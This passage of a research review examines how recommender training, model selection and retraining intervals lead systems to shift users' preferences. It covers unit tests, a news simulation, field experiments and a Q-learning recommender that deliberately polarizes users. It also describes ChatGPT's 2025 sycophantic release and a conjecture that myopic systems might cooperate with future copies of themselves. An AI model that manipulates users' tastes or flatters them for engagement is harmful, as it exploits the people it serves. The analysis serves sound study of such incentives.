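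Real effects may be harder to detect. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* compares detecting them to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. The Spotify researchers reduced noise by predicting only how much a listener would later return to the recommended podcast. In illustrative offline experiments, this approach needed up to 120,000 times less data than a more general method. In an A/B test, one policy improvement based on it raised listening time from recommendations by 81% over 60 days.

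They stopped after one improvement, although they note that repeating the process separately for each part of the recommender would in theory lead to the optimal policy. Their target also leaves out some kinds of influence. If a political podcast got a listener interested in other political podcasts, the extra listening to those shows would not count in its favour.

The theory assumes that the existing policy has some chance of showing every available item in every state. Without such exploration, the logs contain no data on what an untried item would do. Even with exploration, retraining can fail if the model's records don't distinguish natural from shifted users. In the two-state example, almost all the data on the influencing item would then come from natural-state users, and the item would look worse than the usual one at every refit. The recommender would never start influencing anyone,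 however long a period the label covered, although influencing everyone would earn more.

### Changing catalogues and re-ranking

The convergence argument also assumes that the decision process stays the same between refits. New items do not necessarily break this assumption, because a model that has learned the long-run value of political videos can apply it to new ones. A change in what users respond to is more disruptive. If shifted users enjoy political commentary only during an eight-week election campaign, a recommender that needs nine weeks of new logs will start influencing users too late, while one that trains only on the latest week's logs could start after a week.

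Many services also filter or rearrange the model's choices before showing them, for example to make a page more diverse. Carroll and colleagues say that researchers have not yet studied how much this weakens the influence of either greedy or reinforcement learning systems.

The two-state example suggests that the effect could be large. Suppose a re-ranker randomly replaces some influencing items with the usual item, which returns shifted users to the natural state. If it replaces more than a third of them, the gain never makes up for the initial loss, however many steps the label covers. If it replaces one in five, influence still yields a net gain, but only if the label covers at least five steps instead of four.

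## How choosing among models rewards long-run influence

Training a recommender only on immediate clicks does not reward it for giving up clicks today to get more next month. But operators usually train several versions, compare the results and keep the best, and the comparison can cover a much longer period than any single model's training target.

Suppose an operator has two models that both predict the next click. The second has a different exploration setting, so it shows new users a lot of political commentary in their first week. If the users resemble the cooking enthusiast and the operator compares clicks over a month, the second model wins, and later models inherit its setting. An outer loop is any process that, like this one, compares whole models and keeps the better ones. Here it has rewarded influence that neither model had an incentive to seek.

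Krueger and colleagues were apparently the first to study this effect, in 2020. They asked whether an outer loop could reveal an incentive that myopic training had hidden.

### Population-based training

Their main outer loop was population-based training, which *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced as a way to tune hyperparameters while training continues. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that control how a model learns. In Krueger and colleagues' version, a population of learners trains in parallel:

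1. Each learner trains by its own rule for T steps. T is the selection interval.
2. The outer loop scores every learner.
3. It overwrites the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%. The copies include the learned parameters as well as the hyperparameters.
4. It makes small random changes to all the learners' hyperparameters, and the cycle starts again.

Many tuning methods select only hyperparameters, so they affect a model's behaviour indirectly. Population-based training can copy a model's behaviour directly, many times in one training run.

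The outer loop of population based training, which chooses among learners, also has a limited horizon. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes it as greedy, because choosing whichever learner is ahead now can lower performance later in training. The outer loop still rewards influence if its choices depend on some consequences that the learners' own training leaves out.

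### Two tests of myopic learners

Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should act on any incentive revealed to it. In both, the learner can improve later results by accepting a worse result now. It passes if it ignores later results and takes the better result now.

The first test is a prediction problem. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance, σ², from the error one step later. This reduces total error if σ² is above 0.25. The learners adjust their predictions using only the current error, so this adjustment doesn't reward them for making the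 next step easier.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the reward at the next step by 1, so it increases the total discounted reward only if γ > ½. The learners had γ = 0 and should therefore have defected, although constant defection earns −½ per step and constant cooperation earns 0.

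The learners almost always passed both tests without an outer loop, but large populations often failed under population-based training, sacrificing current accuracy in the prediction test and cooperating in the dilemma. The outer loop scored learners only on the last step of each interval, using the same performance measure as their own training.

Shorter intervals and larger populations both led to more failures. Shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to select, and larger populations are more likely to include an unusually non-myopic learner for it to copy. For example, if one learner in 200 were this non-myopic by chance, about 5% of populations of 10 would include at least one, compared with 39% of populations of 100 and 99% of populations of 1,000.

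### Cooperation without a longer horizon

Population-based training also produced cooperation at T = 1, when each score covers a single step, so a longer horizon can't explain the result. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop responds to a correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so its current score includes the reward for that earlier cooperation.

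They illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. The outer loop replaces one learner after every step, and the learners do no training of their own. Krueger and colleagues follow the first two steps and then say that the cycle repeats. Continuing with the same rules shows that defection dies out:

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Replacement after the step |
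|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | 1 stays a defector |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | 1 stays a cooperator |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | 2 becomes a cooperator |

Each defector gains once from having cooperated earlier and then falls behind. Learner 2 earns −1 at the sixth step, but the outer loop can replace it only with another cooperator, and every learner earns 0 from the seventh step on.

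Krueger and colleagues ran two controls to separate the effect of a longer horizon from that of correlation. In the first, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the sum of rewards over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when T was above 1, as expected if the longer horizon is the cause.

The second control used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. In three of five runs, the learner cooperated 80–90% of the time. This learner keeps an average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If it had cooperated and defected equally often at the previous step, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But the learner tends to repeat its last action, so while it keeps defecting, most defections earn −½ and their average falls. The average for cooperating barely changes because the learner seldom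 tries it. Eventually defecting has the lower average, and the learner goes back to cooperating, which earns 0 as long as it continues.

This result depended on an unusual starting point. Krueger and colleagues gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and set its previous action to cooperation. Without this kind of initialization, the learner always learned to defect. With it, 10 of 30 runs, including the three from the first set, ended with the learner mostly cooperating. This behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

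*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) gives a fuller theory of a similar effect between two Q-learners. Their estimates move together, so each rarely learns what happens when it cooperates and the other defects. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) suggests another route, in which a myopic system might cooperate with future copies of itself, for instance by manipulating a recommender's users. This is a conjecture about how a system might reason, and the paper doesn't test it on recommenders. No replication of Krueger and colleagues' own experiments appears to have been published.

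Recommendation logs can contain the same kind of correlation as the dilemma. If a model's records leave out a user's earlier exposure to political commentary, the model can credit today's video with clicks that last week's videos helped produce.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They run N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If N is larger than the selection interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

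With swapping, a cooperating learner in the dilemma loses ½ and moves on, and the next learner to arrive collects the benefit. Cooperating therefore lowers a learner's score relative to its rivals. A single defector among cooperators earns ½ at every step, while the learner that follows it into each copy of the dilemma earns −1, so the outer loop copies the defector.

In both unit tests, swapping reduced the non-myopic behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. All the Q-learning runs also passed. The main exception was small populations with short intervals, such as ten learners with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

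### The news experiment

Krueger and colleagues then built a simplified news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to her interests. Users of her type then become more interested in the top article's topic. Their loyalty to the service also changes depending on how much the article interested her, so some types visit more often over time and others less.

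The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 learners with and without population-based training over 20 trials. This training added an outer loop that selected learners for accuracy every ten steps. The loop only copied learners, without changing their hyperparameters, so any effect came from selecting learned behaviour.

With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, and so did the pace of change in the user base and in users' interests, which also changed more overall. In many runs, a single type of user dominated the service after a few hundred steps. Among learners with the same accuracy, population-based training caused larger shifts above 60% accuracy but smaller ones below it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

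Preferences drift in this simulation with every model, because showing a topic always makes it more popular. The experiment therefore tests whether selection increases the drift. Some of the increase could come from faster learning, since a recommender that quickly settles on a topic also promotes it sooner. Comparing learners at equal accuracy only partly addresses this concern, because they may reach that accuracy at different times and with different users.

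Context swapping had no significant effect on the speed or size of the shifts under population-based training. It mainly made learning harder for recommenders without the outer loop. Krueger and colleagues plausibly explain that the copies start with identical users but diverge, so behaviour that works in one copy may not work in the next. Still, the experiment lacks the control evidence that made the unit tests convincing, where the behaviour disappeared once swapping removed the incentive.

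The simulation's results also depended on the user types being about equally common at the start and on loyalty changing faster than interests. A service might behave differently if its users rarely leave but their tastes change easily.

### A/B tests and parameter searches as outer loops

Real platforms constantly choose among models. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. The participants agreed that platforms care most about long-term business outcomes, which typical tests are too short to measure directly.

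Some tests do measure whether users come back. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. The new model increased clicks on saved items that users revisited, and the increase was larger over seven days than on the same day. An operator who keeps models based on such results selects for longer-term behaviour, whatever the models' training targets are.

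Automated searches do the same with less human involvement. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the cross-entropy method, which tries many settings, keeps the best and samples new ones near them, as widely used to tune ranking parameters. At Kuaishou, these parameters include eight weights that set how much a video's rank depends on its predicted watch time, likes, follows and so on. A search that scored the weights by how soon users returned could reward influence even if every prediction were myopic.

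An outer loop can also determine the horizon of the models it selects. Cai and colleagues set γ to 0.95 for their reinforcement learning system because that value performed best. They discount only between visits, so the effective horizon is 20 visits. If influencing users improves results at longer horizons, choosing γ by performance will favour those horizons, even if the engineers never considered influence.

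YouTube has automated much of the search. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that propose changes to YouTube's recommender, including its reward. One agent screens ideas using quick offline measures, and another chooses candidates for live tests and ranks them by the company's main business metrics. Engineers had spent several months trying to tune four parameters of the reward without finding a setting that improved both of the metrics they wanted. The agents tuned them in two weeks using only live results, and the change raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%.

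Engineers still provide the initial research idea and review the final results. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a similar system for search ranking, in which people also control the objectives and the live experiments. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several more such systems. These systems make the outer loop faster and let it change the reward itself, but none of this shows that the agents have found ways to influence users.

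### How far the experiments carry over

A typical A/B test compares only a few models, whereas Krueger and colleagues used populations of up to 1,000. If one candidate in 200 happened to influence users profitably, a test of two models would include such a candidate about 1% of the time, but a platform that tried 10,000 new candidates a year would encounter about 50. The YouTube agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while the human workflow runs between one and ten.

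Selecting among a few candidates is also a weak way to build complex behaviour. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that outer loops may exert much less pressure than the training they surround. This fits Cai and colleagues' simulation, in which users returned after an average of 2.04 days with the cross-entropy method and 1.89 days with reinforcement learning designed to bring them back. An outer loop that adjusts eight weights can favour videos that lead to follows, for example, but it can't easily assemble a week-long sequence of videos for one type of user.

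Choosing among a few candidate models may be enough to reward long-run influence if training has already produced that behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company had narrowed many candidates to a handful before live testing. According to four employees, users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers felt something was off, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company launched it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

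This shows that selecting models by user response can favour a trait the operator doesn't want, even when some staff have noticed it. It is weaker evidence of selection for long-run influence, because flattery can please users immediately and OpenAI believes that training changes, including an added reward based on users' ratings, helped cause the problem.

In an ordinary A/B test, each user stays with one model, so a model that changes a user's tastes can score better later in the test. When the operator reassigns users for the next test, the new candidates get users whose tastes have already changed. Reassignment therefore works like slow context swapping, because a model's influence can benefit its later rivals. It doesn't remove the incentive to change tastes within a test that is long enough for the influence to improve the model's results.

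The models in a test often train on each other's data too. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They analysed a test in which some countries received an algorithm that promoted recent content. In the other countries, engagement with the promoted content was higher where viewing had overlapped more with the treated countries before the test, which suggests that the control algorithm had learned from the treatment's data. Sharing data can therefore hide part of a model's advantage, including any advantage it gained by exploring ways to influence users.

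Operators can instead train each model only on data from its own users. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that this removes the bias but has other drawbacks. Brennan and colleagues find that the smaller datasets can introduce a new bias by harming one model more than the other. Separate data would also let a model keep the benefit of what it learns about changing its users, making the test more like population-based training without swapping.

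### The selection interval and the retraining interval

The selection interval can be much longer than the time between refits. At YouTube, training a candidate takes hours, but Wang and colleagues say that live feedback takes days or weeks. A model that updates every ten minutes could still go through selection only once a month.

In the unit tests, shorter selection intervals increased non-myopic behaviour, but this result may not apply to slower influence. Cooperation in the dilemma paid off after one step, so even a two-step interval covered the gain. The push from cooking to politics loses three clicks a day for a week and then gains two a day. The outcome of an A/B test depends on its length and on which days the operator counts:

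| Length of test | All days | Without the first 3 days | Last 7 days only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −21 | −12 | −21 |
| 14 days | −7 | +2 | +14 |
| 21 days | +7 | +16 | +14 |
| 28 days | +21 | +30 | +14 |

A two-week test rejects the model that influences users if the operator counts every click, but accepts it if the operator ignores the first three days. Sigerson and colleagues report that one platform discards the first few days of data to avoid counting reactions to novelty. This precaution is sensible for many changes, but it also hides some of the clicks lost through influence. Scoring only the end of a test, as in the unit tests, can hide the entire loss.

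Typical tests last from three days to three months. Many are too short to reward a push that takes 18 days to show a benefit, and teams usually stop tests early if the first results are very bad. Operators can partly overcome this by using short-term measures to predict long-term results. If a prediction of six-month activity gives enough weight to early signs of a new habit, a one-week test can reward influence whose benefits come much later.

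Short tests can also select for clickbait. For a random group of users, Facebook removed several quality signals from the ranking, including one that demoted clickbait. Sigerson and colleagues report that the group's activity was higher by most measures after one month but lower after two years. They also describe a YouTube test, apparently of the tabloid-content change mentioned earlier. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, so an operator who stopped the test then would have kept the tabloid videos, but by three months watch time had risen above the comparison group's.

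Such reversals seem to be uncommon. In 200 tests at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95% of the time. But Sigerson and colleagues caution that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that companies stop bad tests early, so few long tests start with a large loss. An effect can also change in size without reversing direction. On social media, a ranking change may take about a month to reach half its long-term effect on daily active users.

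The retraining interval affects how much of the gain appears before the operator selects a model. Suppose a model can adapt to the cooking enthusiast's new interest only after it is retrained. With daily retraining, it can start recommending what she now likes during a four-week test. With retraining every five weeks, the test ends first, and the operator sees the loss from changing her tastes but none of the gain.

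## How the retraining interval affects preference drift

A recommender can change its users' tastes even if nothing in its training or selection rewards it for doing so. Suppose a feed predicts only the next click, and its operator never compares models. The feed shows a cooking enthusiast only cooking videos. After a few months, she clicks on seven in ten of them instead of six and has lost what interest she had in politics. When the operator next retrains the feed on its logs, politics falls further behind cooking in the feed's predictions.

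### Drift and planned influence

This is preference drift, because the recommendations changed her taste but the feed did not choose them for that effect. The feed would have started with cooking even if her tastes could not change, because cooking got the most clicks on the first day. The feed learns only from immediate responses, so retraining never makes it plan ahead.

The feed does not influence her in order to increase her later engagement, though Carroll and colleagues' broad definition of an influence incentive could still cover this case if the baseline were, for example, random videos.

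Drift and planned influence can look alike from outside, because in both cases users come to like what the feed shows them and engagement rises. Average engagement can also rise because dissatisfied users leave. An auditor with access to the recommender's predictions could look for times when the feed passes over the item with the highest predicted immediate response. A feed that plans will sometimes do this, but a myopic feed does it only when exploring. A myopic feed would not give up a week of clicks to turn the enthusiast towards politics. Drift therefore tends to strengthen tastes that already produce clicks, while planning can also build tastes that don't produce them yet.

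The check fails when the item that gets the most clicks today also shifts the user's preferences in a way that increases later clicks, because both feeds show that item.

### A model of drift between refits

The following model and its numbers are invented for illustration. A positive number p represents a user's preference, such as how heated she likes her political commentary. At each refit, the recommender estimates p correctly. Until the next refit, it shows content at (1 + b) times that estimate, where b is small and positive. At each step, her preference moves a fraction η of the remaining distance towards the content she sees.

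Over an interval of Δ steps, the distance between her preference and the content shrinks from bp to bp(1 − η)^Δ. Her preference has therefore grown by a factor of

1 + b(1 − (1 − η)^Δ).

The next refit measures the new preference, and the recommender moves its content beyond that. T steps contain T/Δ intervals, so her preference grows by a total factor of

(1 + b(1 − (1 − η)^Δ))^(T/Δ).

With η = 0.05, b = 0.1 and T = 100, the results are:

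| Steps between refits (Δ) | Growth per interval | Total growth factor over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.65 |
| 7 | 3.0% | 1.53 |
| 20 | 6.4% | 1.36 |
| 50 | 9.2% | 1.19 |
| 100 | 9.9% | 1.10 |

When the model is retrained at every step, the content stays about 10% above the user's preference throughout. If one model is used for all 100 steps, her preference rises almost to the level of the content and then stops changing. A single model can raise her preference by at most 10%, however long the retraining interval is.

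Frequent retraining makes drift worse here because of the overshoot, b. If b is zero, the recommender shows the user what she already likes, and her preference doesn't change at any retraining interval. If b is negative, perhaps because the recommender shows blander content, frequent retraining shrinks her preference faster. At b = −0.1, it falls to 61% of its starting value with retraining at every step, but only to 90% with a single model. Frequent retraining therefore speeds up the drift caused by any consistent bias, in either direction.

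A recommender can overshoot a user's tastes without planning to. If users click most on content slightly more intense than their usual taste, a recommender that maximizes the next click will show it to them. Ranking can have a similar effect. A user who likes cooking only twice as much as politics can end up with a feed that shows only cooking, because cooking always ranks higher.

If content that overshoots users' current preferences attracts clicks, slow retraining loses some of them, because users' preferences catch up with the content between updates. An operator who chose the retraining interval by A/B test would then tend to pick a short one, which would increase preference drift.

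### When frequent retraining helps

Frequent retraining reduces drift if the recommender makes a mistake that the next refit corrects. Suppose b = 0, but the first estimate of the user's preference is 50% too high. Her preference moves towards the wrong content until the refit, growing by 2.5% if the refit comes after one step, 32% after 20 steps, and almost 50% after 100.

When refitting errors are random, the effect of the retraining interval depends on how much data each refit uses. If every refit makes an independent error of typical size σ, the errors partly cancel out, and the typical drift over 100 steps is 0.5σ with a refit at every step and 1.4σ with a refit every 20 steps. But if the operator trains only on data collected since the last refit, refitting at every step leaves each refit with a twentieth as much data as refitting every 20 steps. Errors would then typically be about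 4.5 times as large, and the typical drift would be 2.2σ, compared with 1.4σ for the 20-step interval.

Frequent retraining also helps when tastes change for outside reasons. Someone who becomes a vegetarian wants different recipes at once, and an old model may keep steering her back to the old ones. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2026) tested how well retrained models adapt to an abrupt change. The study used five-star book reviews by 1,488 Goodreads users and relabelled half of the second year's books so that they would be new to a model trained on the first year. A model succeeded if its top 20 recommendations included a book that the user had liked. Retraining on both years raised the success rate on second-year books by 18 to 28 percentage points, depending on the algorithm.

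Much of this gain was inevitable, because the older models could not recommend the relabelled books. The test also doesn't model how recommendations change users' tastes, so it supports the claim that retraining helps a recommender follow its users, but not that retraining reduces drift.

### Retraining intervals in use

The commercial systems described earlier update their models at intervals of ten minutes to a week. If a step in the drift model is one day, the user's preference grows over 100 days by 67% with ten-minute intervals, 65% with daily ones and 53% with weekly ones. With monthly retraining it grows by about 30%.

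Retraining every ten minutes rather than every day hardly matters in this example, because the user's taste takes about 20 days (1/η) to change substantially. The interval matters once it is a sizeable fraction of that time. For a mood that changes within an evening, the difference could be large.

These figures depend on how often the recommender updates its estimate of the user, which may be more often than it retrains. Many recommenders take a user's recent clicks as an input, so their predictions change with those clicks even while the model's parameters stay fixed. Switching to monthly retraining might therefore do little to limit drift if user records still updated every day, as they do in TGR's example.

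### Where drift ends

The drift model sets no limit on growth, so it gives absurd results when tastes change quickly. At η = 0.5, with a refit at every step, the user's preference would grow about 130-fold in 100 steps. A real catalogue contains a limited amount of extreme content. Suppose growth in the original example stopped at 65%. The retraining interval would then affect only how long the user's preference took to reach that limit: about 100 steps with a refit at every step, 160 with a refit every 20 steps, and 500 with a refit every 100.

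*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. The model represents each item k by a list of attributes, wₖ, and the user's preferences by a list of the same length, ψ. The user's expected response to an item is the sum of the products of matching entries, wₖ·ψ. The recommender computes an estimate of ψ, called θ, from all past responses as if ψ were fixed, although it changes. It then shows item k with a probability proportional to exp(a wₖ·θ). At a = 0 every item is equally likely, and at high values of a the recommender almost always shows the item with the highest estimated response.

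Each recommendation moves the user's preferences slightly towards the item. These movements shrink over time, because early experiences tend to affect people's tastes more than later ones. Lankireddy and colleagues approximate the average long-run behaviour with differential equations and look for points where the preferences and the estimate both stop changing.

At every such end point, the estimate and the user's preferences both equal the average of the items shown, weighted by how often the recommender shows each. The estimate becomes correct even though the recommender's assumption is wrong, partly because the user's preferences have moved towards the recommendations. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a recommender has left its users' preferences unchanged.

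The number of points where users' preferences can end up depends on how much the recommender explores, which is set by the parameter a. If a is low enough, there is only one end point, and users reach it whatever their initial preferences. Higher values can create several, and a user's initial preferences then affect which one they reach. In an example with three items, users with different initial preferences all reached the same end point at a = 7 but reached different ones at a = 8.

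This recommender learns after every response, so it has no retraining interval. The nearest equivalent is the ratio ρ, which compares how fast tastes change with how fast the recommender's estimate changes. In simulations with ρ = 0.01 and ρ = 10, preferences took different paths to the same end point, because ρ does not affect where the equations place the end points. But if there are several end points, a different path might still take the same user to a different one.

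Lankireddy and colleagues also state that every end point is stable, so a user who starts close enough will settle there. Their proof omits a term, and the statement is not always true. If users can settle at two different points, there must also be an unstable one, like the ridge between two valleys. Their conclusion about speed still holds when the term is restored, because ρ does not affect which end points are stable either.

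In an extension of the analysis to many users who share one recommender, frequent users tend to influence the preferences of others through it. Drift among frequent users could therefore spread to people who rarely use the service.

### Simulations with a retraining interval

Three recent simulations include periodic retraining, but none compares several intervals. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest by comparing weekly retraining with training only once. It simulates where 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of four US metropolitan areas eat over about three years, using daily schedules drawn from location data. On each food trip, a resident either follows a recommendation for a nearby venue with spare capacity or goes where the real person went. At the end of each week, the recommender retrains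 on the previous four months of visits.

Under all four algorithms, at least a fifth of venues lost every visit from the simulated residents, and retraining caused more than half of this loss in each area. Once a venue has no recent visits, the recommender stops suggesting it. A re-ranking step that promoted less popular venues cut the number that lost all their visits by more than half.

Residents' tastes cannot change in this simulation, because those who ignore the recommendations always choose according to the location data. An analyst who saw only the visits might conclude that residents no longer liked the restaurants they had stopped visiting. Retraining can therefore concentrate behaviour without any preference drift. The comparison also does not show whether monthly retraining would do more or less damage than weekly retraining.

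*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* uses a one-month retraining interval throughout. Its simulated users are based on 2,191 Amazon customers, and it measures the diversity of their purchases and how much different users' purchases overlap. After two years, one algorithm had increased this overlap by up to 110% compared with no use of recommendations, while another had reduced it by up to 33%. The choice of algorithm can therefore reverse the effect under the same retraining schedule. The paper describes retraining frequency as likely to matter too, but leaves it to future work.

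*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by most of the same researchers, adds data from the music service Last.fm and again uses monthly retraining. The researchers place it in a line of research that includes a 2018 simulation by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, and say such simulations show how small initial biases grow into large imbalances when users and algorithms adapt to each other.

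In the follow-up, each user's consumption became less diverse over the two years with every algorithm, which Barlacchi and colleagues attribute to the feedback loop. But diversity also fell when users never followed a recommendation, so the decline doesn't show what retraining adds. Without recommendations, a likely cause is the rule for users' own choices, which draws 40% of their options from things they have consumed before. The diversity measure may also contribute, because it compares how often a user has chosen each item over her whole history, so repeat purchases of a few favourites can steadily lower her measured diversity.

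### The sleep-reminder experiment

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment that suggests data from a brief change in recommendations can affect a real feed later. Simulations can't show whether this happens. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

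The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group and the rest to the control group. It raised the reminders' ranking scores for treated users between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost ended once a user had received one reminder, so it could add at most one video to a feed of about 400 a day. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group who were active on the first day. About 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

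The campaign backfired. Treated users spent more time on the app at night than the control group, both during the campaign and for at least eight weeks afterwards:

| Difference from control group | Campaign week | Week 1 after | Week 4 after | Week 8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No clear difference |

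The later increases in total use are much less certain than those in night use. Time spent on live streams, which the campaign did not affect directly, showed no clear difference in any week.

Luo and colleagues explain the result as forced exploration. In their account, the platform had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn whether they liked it. The reminders supplied that data, and the recommender used it to change what it showed after the campaign. Their formal model holds the user's taste fixed and changes only the platform's estimate of it. Because updating the policy is costly, the platform keeps the old one unless the estimate has moved far enough.

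In this account, retraining more often would not solve the original problem, because the logs would still contain too little information about content the feed rarely showed. The account also does not require the recommender to plan, but a platform that launches a sleep campaign and then keeps people up for two more months could easily look manipulative to an outsider.

Changes in the feed offer some support for this explanation. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% larger for treated users than for the control group, and anime's was 2.5% larger. Celebrity entertainment's share was only 0.6% larger, and books' was 2.4% smaller. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain more.

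Treated users also watched a larger fraction of what the feed showed them in almost every category, but this increase did not clearly follow the same pattern. Luo and colleagues argue that it would have if the reminders had acted as advertising for celebrity content. They think a better choice of videos within each category is a simpler explanation.

Luo and colleagues only inferred the recommender's update from the feeds. The ranking also takes account of the time of day, so people who stayed up later might have received more games and anime without any update. Luo and colleagues expected the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimated change is largest in that group, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

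If the campaign worked only through the reminders, receiving a reminder raised night use by about 93% during the campaign week. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their effects look unusually large for such a small change to the feed. They studied only one campaign on one platform and did not measure users' well-being.

The experiment provides little evidence about how often a platform should retrain. Luo and colleagues report only that the platform updates its models in batches rather than in real time. The treatment and control groups also appear to have shared models, so retraining on treated users' data could change the control group's recommendations too. Luo and colleagues point out that this would make the measured effect too small. If the groups did share models, the difference between them probably comes mostly from what the platform recorded about each user rather than from retraining.

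The experiment also cannot rule out preference drift. A week of later nights could have become a habit, which would keep night use high even if the feed had gone back to normal. A follow-up could delete the campaign data for half of the treated users. If their night use fell to the control group's level while the other half's stayed high, the data would be the cause. If night use stayed equally high in both halves, a change in the users themselves would be more likely.

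## What simulations show when the horizon is varied

Field experiments like the sleep campaign rarely reveal what users prefer, and an operator can seldom change a recommender's horizon without changing something else. In a simulation, researchers can set the horizon exactly and read each user's preferences directly, but they also have to write the rule for how recommendations change users. A simulation can therefore show that a recommender would exploit a way of influencing users if it had one, but not that real users can be influenced in that way.

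A simulation with a single long horizon shows only whether influence on users can emerge at all. Adding a myopic recommender shows whether the horizon makes a difference, but locating the threshold at which influence emerges requires testing a range of horizons.

### Polarizing users over 30 recommendations

Kasirzadeh and Evans fixed the horizon at a high value. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one unit of reward per click. The user's preference state consists of three click probabilities:

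| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Recommendations influence users through backlash. When a left-wing user gets a right-wing item, her probability of clicking on left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, and the result is capped at 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing items the same way, and centrists never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization, but they describe their version as greatly simplified.

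The simulation used a γ of 0.999, so a click 29 steps ahead keeps 97% of its weight and, in practice, the length of the episode sets the horizon. The recommender learned through a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy. A deep network might have settled on a harmless policy even if influencing users earned more reward.

The evaluation covered 10,000 episodes for each user. With left-wing users, the recommender mostly showed left-wing and centrist items in the first quarter of the episode, which let it identify the user's type. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing items, despite their low click rate. In the second half it showed left-wing items, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed the centrist user items that matched her initial preferences. The same phases appeared with users who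 were not part of its training, and retraining from scratch produced much the same policy each time.

The centrist serves as a control. The recommender stopped showing unpopular items when they had no effect on later clicks, which is good evidence that it chose the opposing items for their influence.

### Where the threshold should lie

The break-even formula gives an estimate of how short the episodes would have to be for this behaviour to disappear. Showing the strong-left user one right-wing item loses 0.3 expected clicks, the difference between 0.4 and 0.1. Kasirzadeh and Evans do not report the average polarization factor, so this estimate assumes it is 1.1. Her click probability for left-wing items would then rise from 0.4 to 0.44, a gain of 0.04 expected clicks at every later step. The recommender would recover the loss after 7.5 further steps, so showing the item would increase total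 expected clicks only in episodes of nine or more recommendations.

| Assumed factor | Gain per later step | Shortest episode in which one opposing item is worthwhile | Break-even γ if the gain never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
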